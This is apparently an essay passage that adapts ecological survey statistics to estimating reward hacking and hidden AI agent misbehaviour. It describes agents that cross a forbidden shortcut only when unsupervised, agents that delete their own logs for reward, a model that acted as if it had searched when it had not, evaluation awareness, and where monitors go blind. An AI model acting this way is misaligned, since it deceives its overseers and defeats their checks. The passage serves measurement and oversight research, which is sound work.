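
Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that needs no reference policy. The agent first learns a model of the reward from data without any gaming. When a new experience brings a surprising reward, the method trains one copy of the agent with that experience and another without it, and scores both using the agent's current estimates of reward and value. It discards the experience if the copy trained with it scores lower. The method performed about as well as training on the true reward in all seven tasks, although freezing the reward model also did so in five. The method would not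 stop the CoastRunners boat if the reward model had already learned from the initial data to value the targets.

### Planning for the worst reward that fits the proxy

Liu and colleagues keep the comparison with a reference map but change the penalty. They consider every possible true reward that has correlation *r* with the proxy on the reference map, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. If *g* is the agent's proxy gain in standard deviations, its worst-case gain in true reward is

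$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

The term $\chi^2-g^2$ is the part of the change in the map that does not contribute to the proxy gain. The formula penalises only this part, whereas ORPO penalises the whole change. Suppose *r* = 0.6 and $\chi^2$ = 1. With a proxy gain of 0.9, this formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.19, and Laidlaw and colleagues' bound guarantees at least 0.17. With a proxy gain of 1, the guarantees are 0.60 and 0.33. Both become positive when the proxy gain exceeds 0.8, so the new formula gives a tighter lower bound on the true gain but does not certify any additional policies.

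Across the tasks, the new method generally had the best worst-case reward and stayed competitive on true reward. The worst-case result is less surprising, since the method trains for worst-case reward. Liu and colleagues also drew 1,000 possible rewards at each of several correlations for the traffic and pandemic tasks. Their agents had higher average reward and lower variance than ORPO's over a wide range of correlations.

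A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. It identifies the weights under which the agent would perform worst, which could show designers where their proxy is vulnerable. Its advantage shrank when the true reward included features missing from the proxy.

Both versions require choosing a value for *r*. Liu and colleagues tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. They write that there is no principled way to choose *r* yet.

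### Asking people about the difference

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use a reference policy to find out whether an agent's unusual behaviour is bad. They train an agent on the proxy reward, pair its runs with runs from the reference policy, and ask which run in each pair is better. They then learn a correction to add to the proxy, retrain the agent and repeat the process.

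If people prefer the reference policy's run but the proxy ranks it below the agent's, the correction could either raise the reward for the reference run or lower the reward for the agent's run. The method favours lowering the agent's reward, because many loopholes come from proxies that reward something too much. If the proxy already ranks a pair of runs correctly, the method discourages any change.

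On the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato tasks, agents trained on the repaired rewards outperformed both the reference policy and agents trained on the original proxy with a divergence penalty. The method matched or outperformed the alternatives even when the reference policy was randomly initialised. It only needs a reference that provides a useful contrast, whereas a divergence penalty keeps the agent close to the reference and so needs a good one.

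Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the agent's policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that the judgements contain no errors and account for how much better each run could have gone. In the experiments, a program generated the judgements from the true reward, with some random errors. Human judges might do worse, especially if they cannot see everything that matters, as with the robot that only appeared to grasp an object.

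## Occupancy models: estimating misbehaviour that observers miss

Human feedback can repair a reward only if the judges notice when an agent has gamed it. Human and automated monitors both miss some misbehaviour, so a count of the cases they find can be too low. Ecologists have the same problem when a toad is present at a site but stays silent during a survey. MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues introduced a site-occupancy model in *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One* (2002). It estimates the share of sites a species uses, including sites where nobody detected it.

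### Toads that nobody heard

Let ψ be the probability that the species is present at a site, and let *p* be the detection probability, the chance that one survey finds the species if it is there. If *T* surveys of a site detect the species *y* times, the probability of that particular sequence of results is

$$\psi\,p^{y}(1-p)^{T-y}\quad\text{if } y>0,\qquad \psi(1-p)^{T}+(1-\psi)\quad\text{if } y=0.$$

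The expression for *y* = 0 has two terms because a site with no detections may be empty, or the species may be there and every survey missed it. The analyst multiplies the probabilities for all sites and finds the values of ψ and *p* that maximize the product.

The method needs repeat surveys because a single survey can estimate only the product of ψ and *p*. If one survey finds the species at 12 per cent of sites, the species could be present at 40 per cent of them with a detection probability of 0.3, or at 15 per cent with a detection probability of 0.8. Two surveys would both find it at 3.6 per cent of sites in the first case and 9.6 per cent in the second, so repeat detections distinguish the two.

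With a detection probability of 0.3 and five surveys, the chance of missing the species every time at a site it uses is 0.7⁵, or 17 per cent. If observers find it at 20 of 100 sites, those 20 are about 83 per cent of the sites it uses, so the estimated share of sites in use is 0.20/0.83, or 24 per cent. About four of the 80 apparently empty sites are therefore in use, which gives each a 5 per cent chance of being occupied. If the 100 sites are a random sample, the standard error of the estimate is about 5 percentage points, which is larger than the 4-point correction.

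MacKenzie and colleagues applied the model to wetlands in Maryland, where volunteers went out after sundown and listened for frogs and toads for three minutes per visit. They visited each of 29 sites about nine times on average and heard American toads at 10 of them, or 34 per cent. The model estimated that toads were present at 49 per cent of the sites, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. For spring peepers, which are easier to hear, the model raised the figure only from 83 to 85 per cent.

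In simulations, the estimates had little bias when the detection probability was at least 0.3 and there were five or more surveys. With two surveys, the detection probability had to be about 0.5 to keep bias this low. When detection was poor, the estimate sometimes went to 100 per cent, because a few scattered detections are consistent with a species that is everywhere but almost impossible to find. MacKenzie and colleagues advise caution about estimates near 100 per cent when the detection probability is below 0.15, especially with fewer than seven surveys.

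### Tasks in place of ponds

For an artificial agent, a site could be a task or a code repository that contains a loophole. There are two ways to survey it, and they estimate different quantities.

| | Rerun the agent on each task | Reread one recorded run of each task |
|---|---|---|
| Site | The task | The recorded run |
| Survey | A new run, read once by a monitor | Another reading of the same run |
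| Presence | The agent exploits the task on at least some runs | This run contains an exploit |
| Reasons for a miss | The agent did not use the exploit this time, or the monitor overlooked it | The monitor overlooked it |

Suppose an agent exploits 24 of 100 tasks, in half of its runs on each, and a monitor notices 60 per cent of exploits. The chance of detecting an exploit in a new run of one of those 24 tasks is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so five runs per task should reveal about 20 of them. Rereading a single run of each task would instead give an estimate of the share of runs that contain an exploit, which is 12 per cent. Neither figure is an occupancy measure in the reinforcement learning sense.

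The basic model requires closure, meaning that no site changes between surveys. A recorded run satisfies this exactly. Reruns satisfy it if engineers freeze the agent, reset the repository and erase the agent's notes. Otherwise, the agent might find a loophole on its third run and use it on every later run. Field biologists often have to relax this condition. *Distribution and habitat use patterns of the endangered Central American clouded oncilla*, a camera-trap study of a small wild cat, interprets occupancy as the probability that the cat uses a site, because the cats roam widely.

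Training violates the closure assumption because it is meant to change the agent's behaviour. *Estimating site occupancy, colonization, and local extinction* extends the model to changing populations by estimating how often a species arrives at empty sites and disappears from occupied ones. Engineers could treat checkpoints as seasons and estimate how many tasks the agent has begun to exploit since the last one. This would also separate changes in the agent from changes in the monitor. If the agent exploits 24 per cent of tasks at every checkpoint, but a better monitor raises the detection probability from 0.3 to 0.6, the share of tasks on which a single survey finds exploits would rise from about 7 to 14 per cent.

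### Monitors with the same blind spot

The model also assumes that surveys of the same site are independent and that every occupied site is equally easy to detect, apart from differences the analyst has measured. Automated monitors can easily violate both assumptions. Suppose 40 per cent of runs contain an exploit. In half of those runs the exploit is obvious, and the monitor detects it with probability 0.6 per reading. In the other half it is of a kind the monitor never detects. The readings will look the same as if 20 per cent of runs contained an exploit, so the model will estimate 20 per cent. More readings by the same monitor will narrow the interval around that estimate without correcting it.

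Using several monitors helps only if they miss different exploits. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 examples, half of them containing misbehaviour. They also trained a small open model on 153,581 examples of misbehaviour and harmless behaviour. This model improved mainly on misbehaviour similar to its training examples, but not reliably on strategies it had not seen. Several monitors trained on the same known exploits could therefore all miss the same new one.

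Ecologists have argued over how much unequal detectability biases occupancy estimates. Welsh, Lindenmayer and Donnelly (2013), in *Fitting and Interpreting Occupancy Models*, fitted the model to two small woodland birds in Australia, and for one species the estimates varied between 0 and 100 per cent. They then simulated birds that are easier to detect where they are more abundant. The occupancy model was about as biased as an analysis that ignored missed detections, and nothing in the data showed how large the bias was. They concluded that ignoring missed detections can be better than correcting for them.

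Guillera-Arroita, Lahoz-Monfort, MacKenzie and colleagues (2014) replied with their own simulations in *Ignoring Imperfect Detection in Biological Surveys Is Dangerous*. The table gives the average squared error of each approach with two surveys per site.

| Simulation | Sites | Occupancy model | Ignoring misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection varies only with a measured feature | 55 | 0.047 | 0.017 |
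| Detection varies only with a measured feature | 165 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Detection also varies with abundance, as in Welsh and colleagues | 55 | 0.028 | 0.032 |
| Detection also varies with abundance, as in Welsh and colleagues | 165 | 0.017 | 0.023 |

Ignoring misses did much better in the first row because the occupancy model's estimate was so imprecise with 55 sites. But ignoring misses gave nearly the same estimate when true occupancy was 40 per cent as when it was 80 per cent and detection was poorer, so an analyst could not know how wrong the estimate was. Guillera-Arroita and colleagues also considered the abundance simulation extreme. In one group of sites, the species was almost undetectable at more than a fifth of the sites it occupied and easy to detect at another fifth. With less extreme variation in detectability, the occupancy model was clearly better.

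In a short rejoinder, *Adjusting for One Issue while Ignoring Others Can Make Things Worse*, Welsh, Lindenmayer and Donnelly (2015) replied that examples where the correction works do not refute one where it fails, and that the data cannot show which case applies. The example of the monitor that never recognises half the exploits supports this last point. Royle (2006) had already shown, in *Site occupancy models with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, that models which fit the data equally well can give very different estimates of occupancy.

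Engineers can test directly for unequal detectability, which field biologists usually cannot do. They can plant several kinds of exploit in recorded runs and measure how often a monitor catches each kind. This works only for exploits that somebody has thought of. It also does not help with an agent that behaves differently when it is being watched, because monitoring then changes the behaviour it is meant to measure.

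### When monitors raise false alarms

In the basic model, one detection proves that a species is present. But monitors sometimes flag harmless behaviour, and repeated readings make a false alarm more likely. If a monitor has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm at each reading, a harmless run has a 23 per cent chance of at least one in five independent readings and a 64 per cent chance in twenty. Yang and colleagues found that monitors that miss less misbehaviour tend to raise more false alarms.

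Royle and Link (2006), in *Generalized Site Occupancy Models Allowing for False Positive and False Negative Errors*, add a second detection probability. An occupied site produces a detection with probability $p_{11}$, and an empty one produces a false detection with probability $p_{10}$. The probability of a site's results becomes

$$\psi\,p_{11}^{\,y}(1-p_{11})^{T-y}+(1-\psi)\,p_{10}^{\,y}(1-p_{10})^{T-y}.$$

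When $p_{10}$ is zero, this reduces to the model of MacKenzie and colleagues.

Even rare false detections can make the basic model overestimate occupancy. Royle and Link simulated five surveys per site with a true occupancy of 60 per cent and a detection probability of 0.6. The basic model estimated about 70 per cent occupancy with a false-detection rate of 5 per cent, and 78 per cent with a rate of 10 per cent. The extended model estimated about 60 per cent in both cases. In data from 50 roadside stops, each surveyed 11 times, the extended model lowered the occupancy estimate for the common yellowthroat, a bird, from 72 to 36 per cent.

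However, two sets of values always fit the data equally well. In Royle and Link's example, 80 per cent of sites are occupied, and the detection rate is 70 per cent at occupied sites and 40 per cent at empty ones. Swapping the two rates and changing occupancy to 20 per cent gives the same probabilities. They therefore assume that detections are more common at occupied sites, which is reasonable for any useful monitor.

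That assumption does not determine whether sites with few detections are occupied. The yellowthroat data are consistent with the bird being present at 36 per cent of stops and observers wrongly reporting it on 10 per cent of visits to the others. They are equally consistent with the bird being present at every stop but much scarcer at 64 per cent of them. Similarly, if a task is flagged on one run in ten, the flags might be false alarms, or the agent might exploit the task one time in ten.

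Engineers can find out by checking some of the flags. *Mislabeled and Misunderstood* (2026), a survey of large mammals in India, abandoned its false-positive models because they did not converge, and counted only detections that the researchers were certain of. Engineers could likewise count only exploits they can reproduce. Discarding uncertain flags lowers the detection probability, but the basic model can correct for that if the remaining detections meet its other assumptions.

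### Correcting a failure rate with human labels

Human labels can also correct an overall failure rate without repeated readings. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, consider a language model that judges another model's replies. If *R* is the true failure rate, *d* is the share of failures that the judge flags and *f* is the share of acceptable replies that it flags, the total share flagged is

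$$R_J=f+(d-f)R,\qquad\text{so}\qquad R=\frac{R_J-f}{d-f}.$$

Suppose a judge flags 90 per cent of failures and 10 per cent of acceptable replies. If it flags 14 per cent of all replies, the true failure rate is (0.14 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 5 per cent, little more than a third of the flagged rate.

In practice, developers have to estimate *d* and *f* from a small set of replies that people have labelled. Feng and colleagues allow for this uncertainty when testing whether the failure rate is below a tolerance α. The model passes, with about a 5 per cent risk of passing wrongly, if the share flagged is below

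$$\alpha'-1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n_J}+\frac{\alpha^2 d(1-d)}{n_1}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2 f(1-f)}{n_0}},\qquad \alpha'=f+(d-f)\alpha.$$

Here $n_J$ is the number of replies that only the judge has read, $n_1$ is the number that people have labelled as failures, and $n_0$ is the number that people have labelled as acceptable.

The number of human labels can easily be the limiting factor. With the same judge, a tolerance of 5 per cent, 10,000 judged replies and 100 human labels of each kind, the threshold is 9.3 per cent. The judge flags 10 per cent of acceptable replies, so even a model that never fails would usually not pass. With 1,000 labelled acceptable replies, the threshold rises to 12.4 per cent, and a model can pass if its corrected failure rate is below about 3 per cent. Feng and colleagues show that using the judge works better than relying on the human labels alone only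 if the judge is accurate enough.

The correction also assumes that the judge is as accurate on new replies as on the labelled ones. If 5 per cent of replies fail in a new way that the judge catches only half the time, it will flag 12 per cent of all replies, and the formula will give a failure rate of 2.5 per cent. An agent that finds a new exploit could therefore look safer than it is.

### Counting actions missing from every log

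Monitors cannot detect actions that no log recorded, but capture-recapture, the older method on which occupancy models build, can estimate how many there were. To estimate the size of a population, biologists mark the animals they catch, release them and count how many of the next catch carry marks.

Suppose one log records 80 actions, another records 60, and 48 appear in both. The second log caught 48 of the first log's 80 actions, or 60 per cent. If it caught the same share of all actions, its 60 records imply a total of 100. The logs together contain 92 different actions, so eight are missing from both. The number missing can also be calculated directly:

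$$\frac{\text{only in the first}\times\text{only in the second}}{\text{in both}}=\frac{32\times12}{48}=8.$$

If some actions can't appear in either log, the estimate will be too low. Suppose an outage hides 50 of the 100 actions from both logs, which otherwise work as before. They now record 40 and 30 actions, with 24 in common, so the estimated total is 40 × 30/24 = 50, which leaves out the 50 hidden actions.

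Matching errors usually raise the estimate instead, because the overlap shrinks when two records of the same action fail to match. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) works out a simple case in which one list is complete and some entries in the other are wrong. If only 80 per cent of the second list's entries are correct, the estimate is 1/0.8 = 1.25 times the true total.

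In the study of missing agent actions cited at the start, Theodoro tested the method on synthetic data from language-model agents working through invented office and infrastructure tickets. In the first four experiments, a program deleted records from complete logs. In the fifth, recorded sessions replayed on a live system while Theodoro shut down and restarted the two relays that carried its logs, so the losses came from real software.

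On average, 6.8 per cent of the actions in the main live condition were missing from every record. The total number of actions was estimated by comparing the two activity logs, combined, with the final state of the system, such as changed files and sent messages. This estimate had a median error of about 4 actions in runs of 316 to 353. Counting every action that appeared in any record missed about 23 actions on average. An estimate from the two activity logs alone was about 54 actions too low on average, because the same outage had stopped both from recording. Its 95 per cent interval contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs.

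Theodoro derives six conditions for relying on the estimate. The last column gives the share of 95 per cent intervals that contained the true count when a condition failed.

| Condition | How it failed | Intervals containing the true count |
|---|---|---|
| No trusted counter numbers every action | A working counter would make the estimate unnecessary | – |
| Analysts can match records exactly | They matched actions by their effects, which confused similar actions | 89% and 40% in two environments |
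| At least two logs list every action individually, and neither loses a batch as a unit | Logs recorded a script as one action, or lost all its lines together | 76% and 47% |
| One record is of a different kind, such as the final state | Only the two activity logs were available | 4% |
| The final state shows lost actions as often as other actions | Logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the final state could not show | 19% |
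| The interval allows for losses in blocks | Logs lost 12 actions in a row | 56% |

Engineers have to check these conditions by reviewing the system's design, because the estimate doesn't show when one of them fails. Batch tools may be a common problem. When Theodoro gave one agent a tool for running scripts, the agent used it for 86 per cent of its actions.

The method works better when records are lost by accident than when an agent conceals its actions. An agent could violate the fifth condition by deleting log records of actions that leave no trace in the final state. Theodoro cites research in which agents, without being asked, deleted parts of their own logs when this raised their reward. Nothing in the live test altered records on purpose.

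### How many kinds of exploit remain undiscovered

Software testers similarly want to know how many kinds of program behaviour their tests have not yet reached. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats these behaviours as species. A fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of semi-random inputs to other software, is like a biologist sampling insects in a rainforest. Most of the information about undiscovered species comes from the rare ones already found.

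If $f_1$ species have appeared exactly once in *n* samples and $f_2$ have appeared exactly twice, two standard estimates are

$$\text{chance that the next sample is new}\approx\frac{f_1}{n},\qquad \text{total species}\approx S+\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2},$$

where *S* is the number of species found so far. The first is the Good–Turing estimate and the second is Chao1.

Böhme ran a fuzzer on an image-processing library for a week. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had found 4,944 execution paths, of which 447 had appeared once and 70 twice. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives an estimated chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would follow a new path. No crash had occurred, and a first crash would count as a new path, so the same figure was an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause a detectable crash. The limit of 3/*n* for *n* trials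 without a crash would be lower, at about 1 in 21 million, but it applies only to independent inputs from a fixed source.

At 12 hours, the Chao1 estimate was about 6,370 paths in total. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. The first estimate therefore implied about three times as many undiscovered paths at 12 hours as the later one did. One possible reason is that this fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new paths, so it does not sample at random. Adaptive sampling can also make the remaining risk look smaller than it is. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites later work that found existing methods significantly underestimate this risk for fuzzers of this type.

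For a coding agent, a species could be a kind of exploit. Suppose 1,000 runs reveal 12 kinds, six of them seen once and three seen twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run reveals a new kind is about 0.6 per cent, and the Chao1 estimate of the total number of kinds is 18. Both estimates are rough and apply only to the same agent on the same mix of tasks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an error bound for the Good–Turing estimate that holds for any distribution. With 1,000 independent runs, the bound is 16 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. The typical error is much smaller, but a developer who needs a guarantee would need far more runs.

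The estimate also depends on what counts as a separate kind of exploit. If an analyst decides that two of the exploits seen once are really the same, Chao1 falls from 18 to 13. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem in grouping pieces of text by the words they shared. Under a strict standard of similarity, nearly every piece was its own species and the number of species seemed unlimited, but a looser standard gave finite totals from the same data, from about 191 for one benchmark to about 550 for another. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good–Turing estimates to deployed machine-learning systems, likewise treats the choice of categories as a key step. It would make sense to group exploits that the same repair would prevent, since the total would then estimate how many repairs are still needed.

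## Agents that behave differently when watched

A site-occupancy model cannot correct for an agent that behaves well only while a monitor is present. Ecologists have a similar problem, because people and their equipment frighten some animals and attract others.

### Animals that avoid people and cameras

*The influence of human disturbance on wildlife nocturnality* (Gaynor, Hojnowski and colleagues, 2018) combined 76 studies of 62 mammal species on six continents. For each species in each study, it compared the share of activity at night under high human disturbance, $X_h$, with the share under low disturbance, $X_l$. Its measure of the effect was $\ln(X_h/X_l)$, which is zero if people make no difference.

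The average over 141 comparisons was 0.31, so disturbance multiplied the night-time share of activity by $e^{0.31}$, or 1.36 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.23 to 1.51). An animal that had divided its activity evenly between day and night would now do 68 per cent of it at night. Harmless activities such as hiking had about as much effect as hunting. A map of the animals' positions could miss this change if the animals kept using the same places at different hours.

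These comparisons are observational, and places with many people also differ in other ways. Gaynor and colleagues mention crops, waste and artificial light as possible contributors. Later results vary more between species. *Human presence and infrastructure impact wildlife nocturnality differently* (Procko, Naidoo and colleagues, 2023) found moderate evidence that black bears in British Columbia became more nocturnal. *Human disturbance increases spatiotemporal associations among mountain forest terrestrial mammal species* found the same shift in carnivores in a Tibetan reserve, but not in hoofed animals there.

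Some animals change their behaviour when they notice a camera trap, which photographs passing animals automatically, although ecologists often describe these traps as non-intrusive. In *Are we getting the full picture?*, Meek, Ballard and colleagues (2016) studied reactions to 233 cameras along trails in Australia. Wild dogs, foxes and feral cats visibly noticed the camera in 67 per cent of encounters by day and 51 per cent at night. Wild dogs turned back before passing the camera in 13 per cent of their daytime encounters, while some cats came closer to investigate. One recognisable wild dog left the trail as its group approached a camera, always stayed 20 to 50 metres away from the camera, and returned to the trail afterwards, so it appeared only in pictures that the other dogs triggered.

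*Camera Traps Can Be Heard and Seen by Animals* concludes that many species can probably see even infrared flashes. But noticing a camera doesn't always change an animal's behavior much. In *Optimising Camera Traps for Monitoring Small Mammals*, stoats reacted to every model of camera without fleeing or becoming wary.

To measure how supervision changes an artificial agent's behavior, engineers need a log that records the agent in the same way with and without a supervisor. Similarly, measuring how camera traps affect an animal would require something like a GPS collar, which records the animal's route whether or not a camera is nearby, because the traps take no pictures of places without cameras.

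### A shortcut that is free when nobody is watching

The Absent Supervisor task of Leike and colleagues reproduces this problem on a small grid. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. It can reach the goal in three steps by crossing a marked tile or in nine by going around it. Each episode has a 50% chance of including a supervisor, and the agent can see whether one is present. It loses 30 points for crossing the tile only if the supervisor is there. The designers want the agent to avoid the tile every time, so their hidden performance function deducts 30 points for every crossing. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives these scores.

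| Path | Reward with supervisor | Reward without supervisor | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, across the tile | 17 | 47 | 17 |
| Long, around the tile | 41 | 41 | 41 |

An agent maximises its reward by taking the long path under supervision and the short one otherwise. Its average reward is then 44, compared with 41 for an agent that always takes the long path, but its average performance is 29 rather than 41. Leike and colleagues trained agents with two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to take the short path when the supervisor was absent. They didn't need any concept of deception, because crossing the tile carried no penalty in those episodes. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes the same task in a set of tests for language-model agents.

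### One pooled map or two separate ones

Suppose a second agent ignores the supervisor and picks a path at random. In 100 episodes, half of them supervised, both agents should take each path about 50 times. That makes 600 moves per agent, 50 of which begin on the marked tile.

| Share of moves begun on the tile | All episodes | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that responds to the supervisor | 8.3% | 0% | 33.3% |
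| Agent that picks a path at random | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

The two pooled maps are identical, so pooling hides the difference, as it did for the robot that waded only on unwatched trips. Episodes are a better unit than moves here, because the first agent's unsupervised episodes are short and contribute only 150 of its 600 moves. That agent crosses the tile in none of its supervised episodes and all of its unsupervised ones.

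Leike and colleagues suggest penalising an agent during training for the mutual information between its actions and the supervisor's presence, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other. For the choice of path, the mutual information is 1 bit for the first agent and zero for the second. An analyst could also use it to summarise the difference between two maps.

Two matching maps show that an agent is consistent. An agent that crosses the unsafe tile in every episode also produces matching maps, so the analyst still has to check each map for hazards.

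### What a single record can reveal

Monitors often have only one record to judge. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, calculates how well any such monitor can do. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of records when an agent complies with a rule and $P_1$ the distribution when it does not. A monitor's balanced accuracy is the average of the share of compliant records it approves and the share of violating records it blocks, so guessing scores 50 per cent. If *A* is the set of records it approves, then

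$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\tfrac12\left[P_0(A)+1-P_1(A)\right]\le\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\text{TV}(P_0,P_1).$$

The inequality holds because the total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of records. A monitor reaches the limit if it approves exactly the records that are more likely under compliance.

Suppose one agent enters a restricted area on 5 per cent of its runs, watched or not, while another enters on 5 per cent of watched runs and 15 per cent of unwatched ones. A monitor is given one unwatched run, recorded only as entry or no entry. The distance between the two agents' unwatched records is 0.10, so no monitor can score above 55 per cent. A monitor that blocks every run with an entry reaches that limit, because it approves 95 per cent of the first agent's runs and blocks 15 per cent of the second's,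 which averages 55 per cent.

The distance can also be zero. In Absent Supervisor, an unsupervised trip across the tile looks the same whether the agent always crosses or crosses only without supervision, so even a perfect monitor could not distinguish the two agents using that record alone.

Xu tested language models as monitors on a privacy problem. An assistant serving many customers states a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the monitor judges whether that detail belongs to another customer. When the other customer's detail was just as plausible, the distance was zero and all nine models scored about 50 per cent. When the leaked detail was of the wrong kind, such as a blood group instead of an address, the distance was 1. A 20-line program then scored 100 per cent, but the models averaged only 60.9 per cent. Asking the models whether the detail was of the right kind raised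 the average for seven of them from 58.9 to 83.8 per cent, which means that much of the shortfall came from not being told what to check.

### Running the same request again

Xu then reran each request with the other customers' data changed. If the detail in the reply changes too, the assistant must be using data it should ignore. The table gives the monitors' average balanced accuracy.

| Information | No comparison rule | With comparison rule |
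|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4%, imagining a second run |
| Two actual runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |

Having the monitors predict the second run did not help, because their predictions matched the actual result only 1.2 per cent of the time. The monitors needed both a real second run and instructions for comparing it with the first.

Two runs can also agree by chance. In a version with random variation, each leaking run revealed one of four values, so two leaking runs matched a quarter of the time. A perfect comparison of two runs would catch 75 per cent of leaks and pass every clean pair, for a balanced accuracy of 87.5 per cent. The monitors scored 88.4 per cent with two runs, 99.3 per cent with four and 99.8 per cent with eight.

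Repeated runs were less dependable for detecting sycophancy, where a model's verdict follows the user's opinion. Monitors given two runs and a rule had an average success rate of 83.9 per cent, but individual monitors ranged from 50 to 100 per cent. Xu mentions models that recognise when they are being tested, but only as an analogy, so these success rates may not apply to them, although the bound does.

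### Comparing one feature or everything

Two harmless runs of a language model rarely match word for word, so the analyst has to decide which differences count. In Xu's tests, monitors that compared only the requested detail caught 99.7 per cent of leaks in that detail and flagged 0.9 per cent of clean replies, but they caught 1.4 per cent of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Monitors that compared everything caught 90.4 per cent of those other leaks but also flagged 75.7 per cent of clean replies.

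Xu also derives a formula for this trade-off. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm if any of the features it compares differs between two runs. Let *P* be the chance that a violation appears in one of those features, and β the chance that none of them varies for a harmless reason. If features vary independently, then

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\tfrac12(1+P\beta).$$

Adding a feature raises *P* but lowers β. The table applies the formula to ten features, each equally likely to contain the violation.

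| Chance that each feature varies harmlessly | Compare one feature | Compare all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55.0% | 95.2% |
| 10% | 54.5% | 67.4% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 50.0% |

Reducing harmless variation can therefore help more than choosing different features. Engineers can start both runs from the same state, or compare the agent's final positions and ignore small differences in its path. The same trade-off applies when an analyst chooses which cells of two maps to compare.

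### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose an agent enters a hazard at rate $p_1$ when watched and $p_2$ when unwatched. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, an analyst needs about

$$n\approx 7.85\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent runs in each condition. The factor 7.85 is $(1.96+0.84)^2$ before rounding, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. For rates of 5 and 15 per cent, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.175/0.01, or about 140 runs.

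| Rate when watched | Rate when unwatched | Runs needed in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 140 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 5% | 6% | 8,200 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 7,800 |

The last row shows that even a threefold increase is hard to detect when the hazard is rare. All these numbers would be higher if the runs were correlated, for example because the agent keeps its notes from one run to the next.

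The two sets of runs should also differ only in supervision. Assigning supervision at random, as in Absent Supervisor, makes a hard episode equally likely in either condition. Engineers can go further and run every task in both conditions, so that the tasks are identical. They could compare scores the same way if they suspect an agent of deliberately underperforming in tests.

### When the agent recognises the test anyway

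The main problem with comparing watched and unwatched behavior is that the agent may use cues other than the supervisor to tell a test from real use. In the Absent Supervisor environment, the agent can see whether the supervisor is present. A language model may infer whether it is being watched from the task or its wording, and its conclusion may not match the experimenter's label.

Suppose an agent enters a hazard on 5 per cent of the runs it identifies as tests and 15 per cent of the others. If it recognises 90 per cent of the supposedly unwatched runs as tests, its hazard rate on those unwatched runs is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6 per cent. The measured difference shrinks from ten percentage points to one, and the analyst needs about 8,200 runs per condition to detect it instead of 140. A study with 140 runs per condition would probably miss the difference and give false reassurance.

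Telling a model that it is in real use may not convince it. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this still estimated a 15 to 55 per cent chance that they were being tested. Text in the style of AI researchers raised their estimates further. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) uses a design that could help separate these influences. One group of agents is told that researchers are monitoring the session, and another is told that researchers are the audience but nobody is monitoring it.

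Ordinary safety tests are easy to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify records of its own behaviour. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of records from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38 per cent of real conversations. By Xu's bound, the total variation distance between the two kinds of record is at least 0.989 − 0.054, or about 0.93. The model relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions.

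A difference between test and deployment maps could come from the tasks, even if the agent never considers whether it is in a test. Williams and colleagues reduce this problem by starting from real conversations. They cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified the simulated and real conversations as tests at rates within a factor of 2.6 of each other.

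The simulations also predicted behaviour after release fairly well. Among misbehaviours whose frequency changed by at least half, they got the direction of change right in 84 per cent of cases. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one. Simulations can also miss rare failures, since one that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

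### Measuring evaluation awareness

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests *evaluation awareness*. The simplest way to measure it is to show a model a record and ask whether it comes from a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this with 12 models and 746 records in *EvalDetectBench*. The chance that a model rated a random test record as more test-like than a random deployment record ranged from 76 to 89 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company.

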